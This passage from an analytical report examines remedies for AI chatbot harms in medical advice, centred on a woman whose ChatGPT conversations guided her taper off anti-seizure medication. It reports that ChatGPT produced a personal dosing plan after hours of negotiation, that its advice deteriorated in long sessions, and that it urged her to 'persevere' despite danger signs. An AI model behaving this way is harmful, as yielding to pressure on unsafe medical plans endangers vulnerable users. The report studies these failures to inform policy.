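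Tanner reports that a company called Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance, while the state considers shared liability. The arrangement shows that a company can accept responsibility for a narrow medical task and get insurance for it, though renewing a drug a doctor has already chosen is much safer than planning how to stop one.

European Union rules that took effect at the end of the summer require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Daily Baltic's *Patients trust AI health advice but expect doctors to take responsibility* (2026) reports that Kristjan Port, a technology commentator for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, doubts that a notice stops people in distress from confiding in a machine. The article also reports that two-thirds of respondents in a survey trusted a chatbot's health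 advice. Wan knew that ChatGPT was a program and considered it a friend anyway, so she would have learned nothing new from a notice.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | When it would have acted | Would it plausibly have changed this case? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing individual dosing plans | Mid-January, before the first reduction | Yes, though she could have made her own plan |
| Mandatory warnings about danger signs | After the lost time, the phone call and the head pain | Yes, if she had believed them |
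| Session limits | During the first long conversation | Perhaps slightly |
| Regulation as a medical device | Before OpenAI offered the feature | Possibly, if it had covered general chatbots |
| Current state chatbot laws | When a user mentions suicide or self-harm | Very unlikely |
| Liability alone | After someone has come to harm | Probably not, but it may protect later patients |

Refusing to provide the tapering schedule would have been the earliest intervention. Wan could still have divided 400 milligrams into steps herself, and the drug's public label describes a two-week taper, but she would have had no forecast of how her speech would improve and no new timetable whenever she asked. ChatGPT would also have had to keep refusing, since Wan reportedly got something close to one cautious answer followed by hours of negotiation.

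A warning triggered by danger signs could have worked at several points, most clearly on the day after the phone call. Wan had epilepsy, was stopping her medication and had just described being unable to speak. A rule that recognized this combination could have produced a warning that she might have had a seizure and should get medical help that day. Instead, at some point near the end, ChatGPT told her "you must persevere", in the translation quoted by Dupré.

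Sending such conversations to human reviewers would be much harder. Suppose 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, one in 10,000 has a hidden emergency, and a detector catches 95% of the emergencies while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else:

- true alarms: 4,000 × 0.95 = 3,800
- false alarms: 39,996,000 × 0.01 ≈ 400,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. An unnecessary warning in the chat takes a user a few seconds to read, but 400,000 unnecessary calls a day to relatives or emergency services would be unworkable. Human review would need a much more precise detector, and users would have to agree beforehand to how they could be reached.

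Detecting dangerous messages is also useless if the company doesn't act on them. OpenAI's systems identified 377 of Adam Raine's messages as self-harm content, Fortune reports. His parents say the company could have stopped dangerous conversations or flagged them for human review, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

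Session limits would address the long conversations in which GPT-4o's advice seems to have deteriorated. An enforced break during the first conversation could have given Wan time to reconsider, and a fresh chat might have restored some of the model's caution. But she could have returned the next morning with the same question, and some of the worst replies were answers to a single short message. OpenAI had introduced reminders to take breaks in August 2025, five months before the taper. Whether Wan saw any is unknown, but her habits suggest that a reminder she could dismiss would not have been enough.

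Device regulation could have forced OpenAI to prove that ChatGPT handled medication safely or to stop it from planning doses. Device makers must also report deaths their products may have caused, generally within 30 days of learning of them. Frequent model updates would be a problem because each could need a new review, although the FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance. The main drawback is that small developers might block health questions entirely if the rules covered every chatbot that could answer one. Limiting the rules to personal dosing and diagnosis would avoid much of that.

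Jain wants OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until it has passed scientific testing and has independent oversight. (Gizmodo attributes the same statement to Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott.) Pusateri answered that more than 250 practicing physicians give continuous feedback on the product. That isn't independent oversight, because OpenAI decides what to do with the feedback. A pause would not have helped Wan, because her reported chats were in the ordinary app.

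An advantage of liability is that regulators don't need to predict the failure. But it works slowly, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described the legal theories in another ChatGPT suit as untested. The Nelson case, an early test of those theories for medical advice, began three months after Wan died. State enforcement can be broader than a family's lawsuit. The Florida Attorney General is suing under the state's consumer protection law, which doesn't generally require proof that a product caused a particular person's death.

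Lawsuits can change a product before any verdict. Within weeks of the Raine suit in August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some conversations showing acute distress to a more careful model. It could have written a similar rule then for people stopping anti-seizure drugs, but no family had yet sued over such a case.
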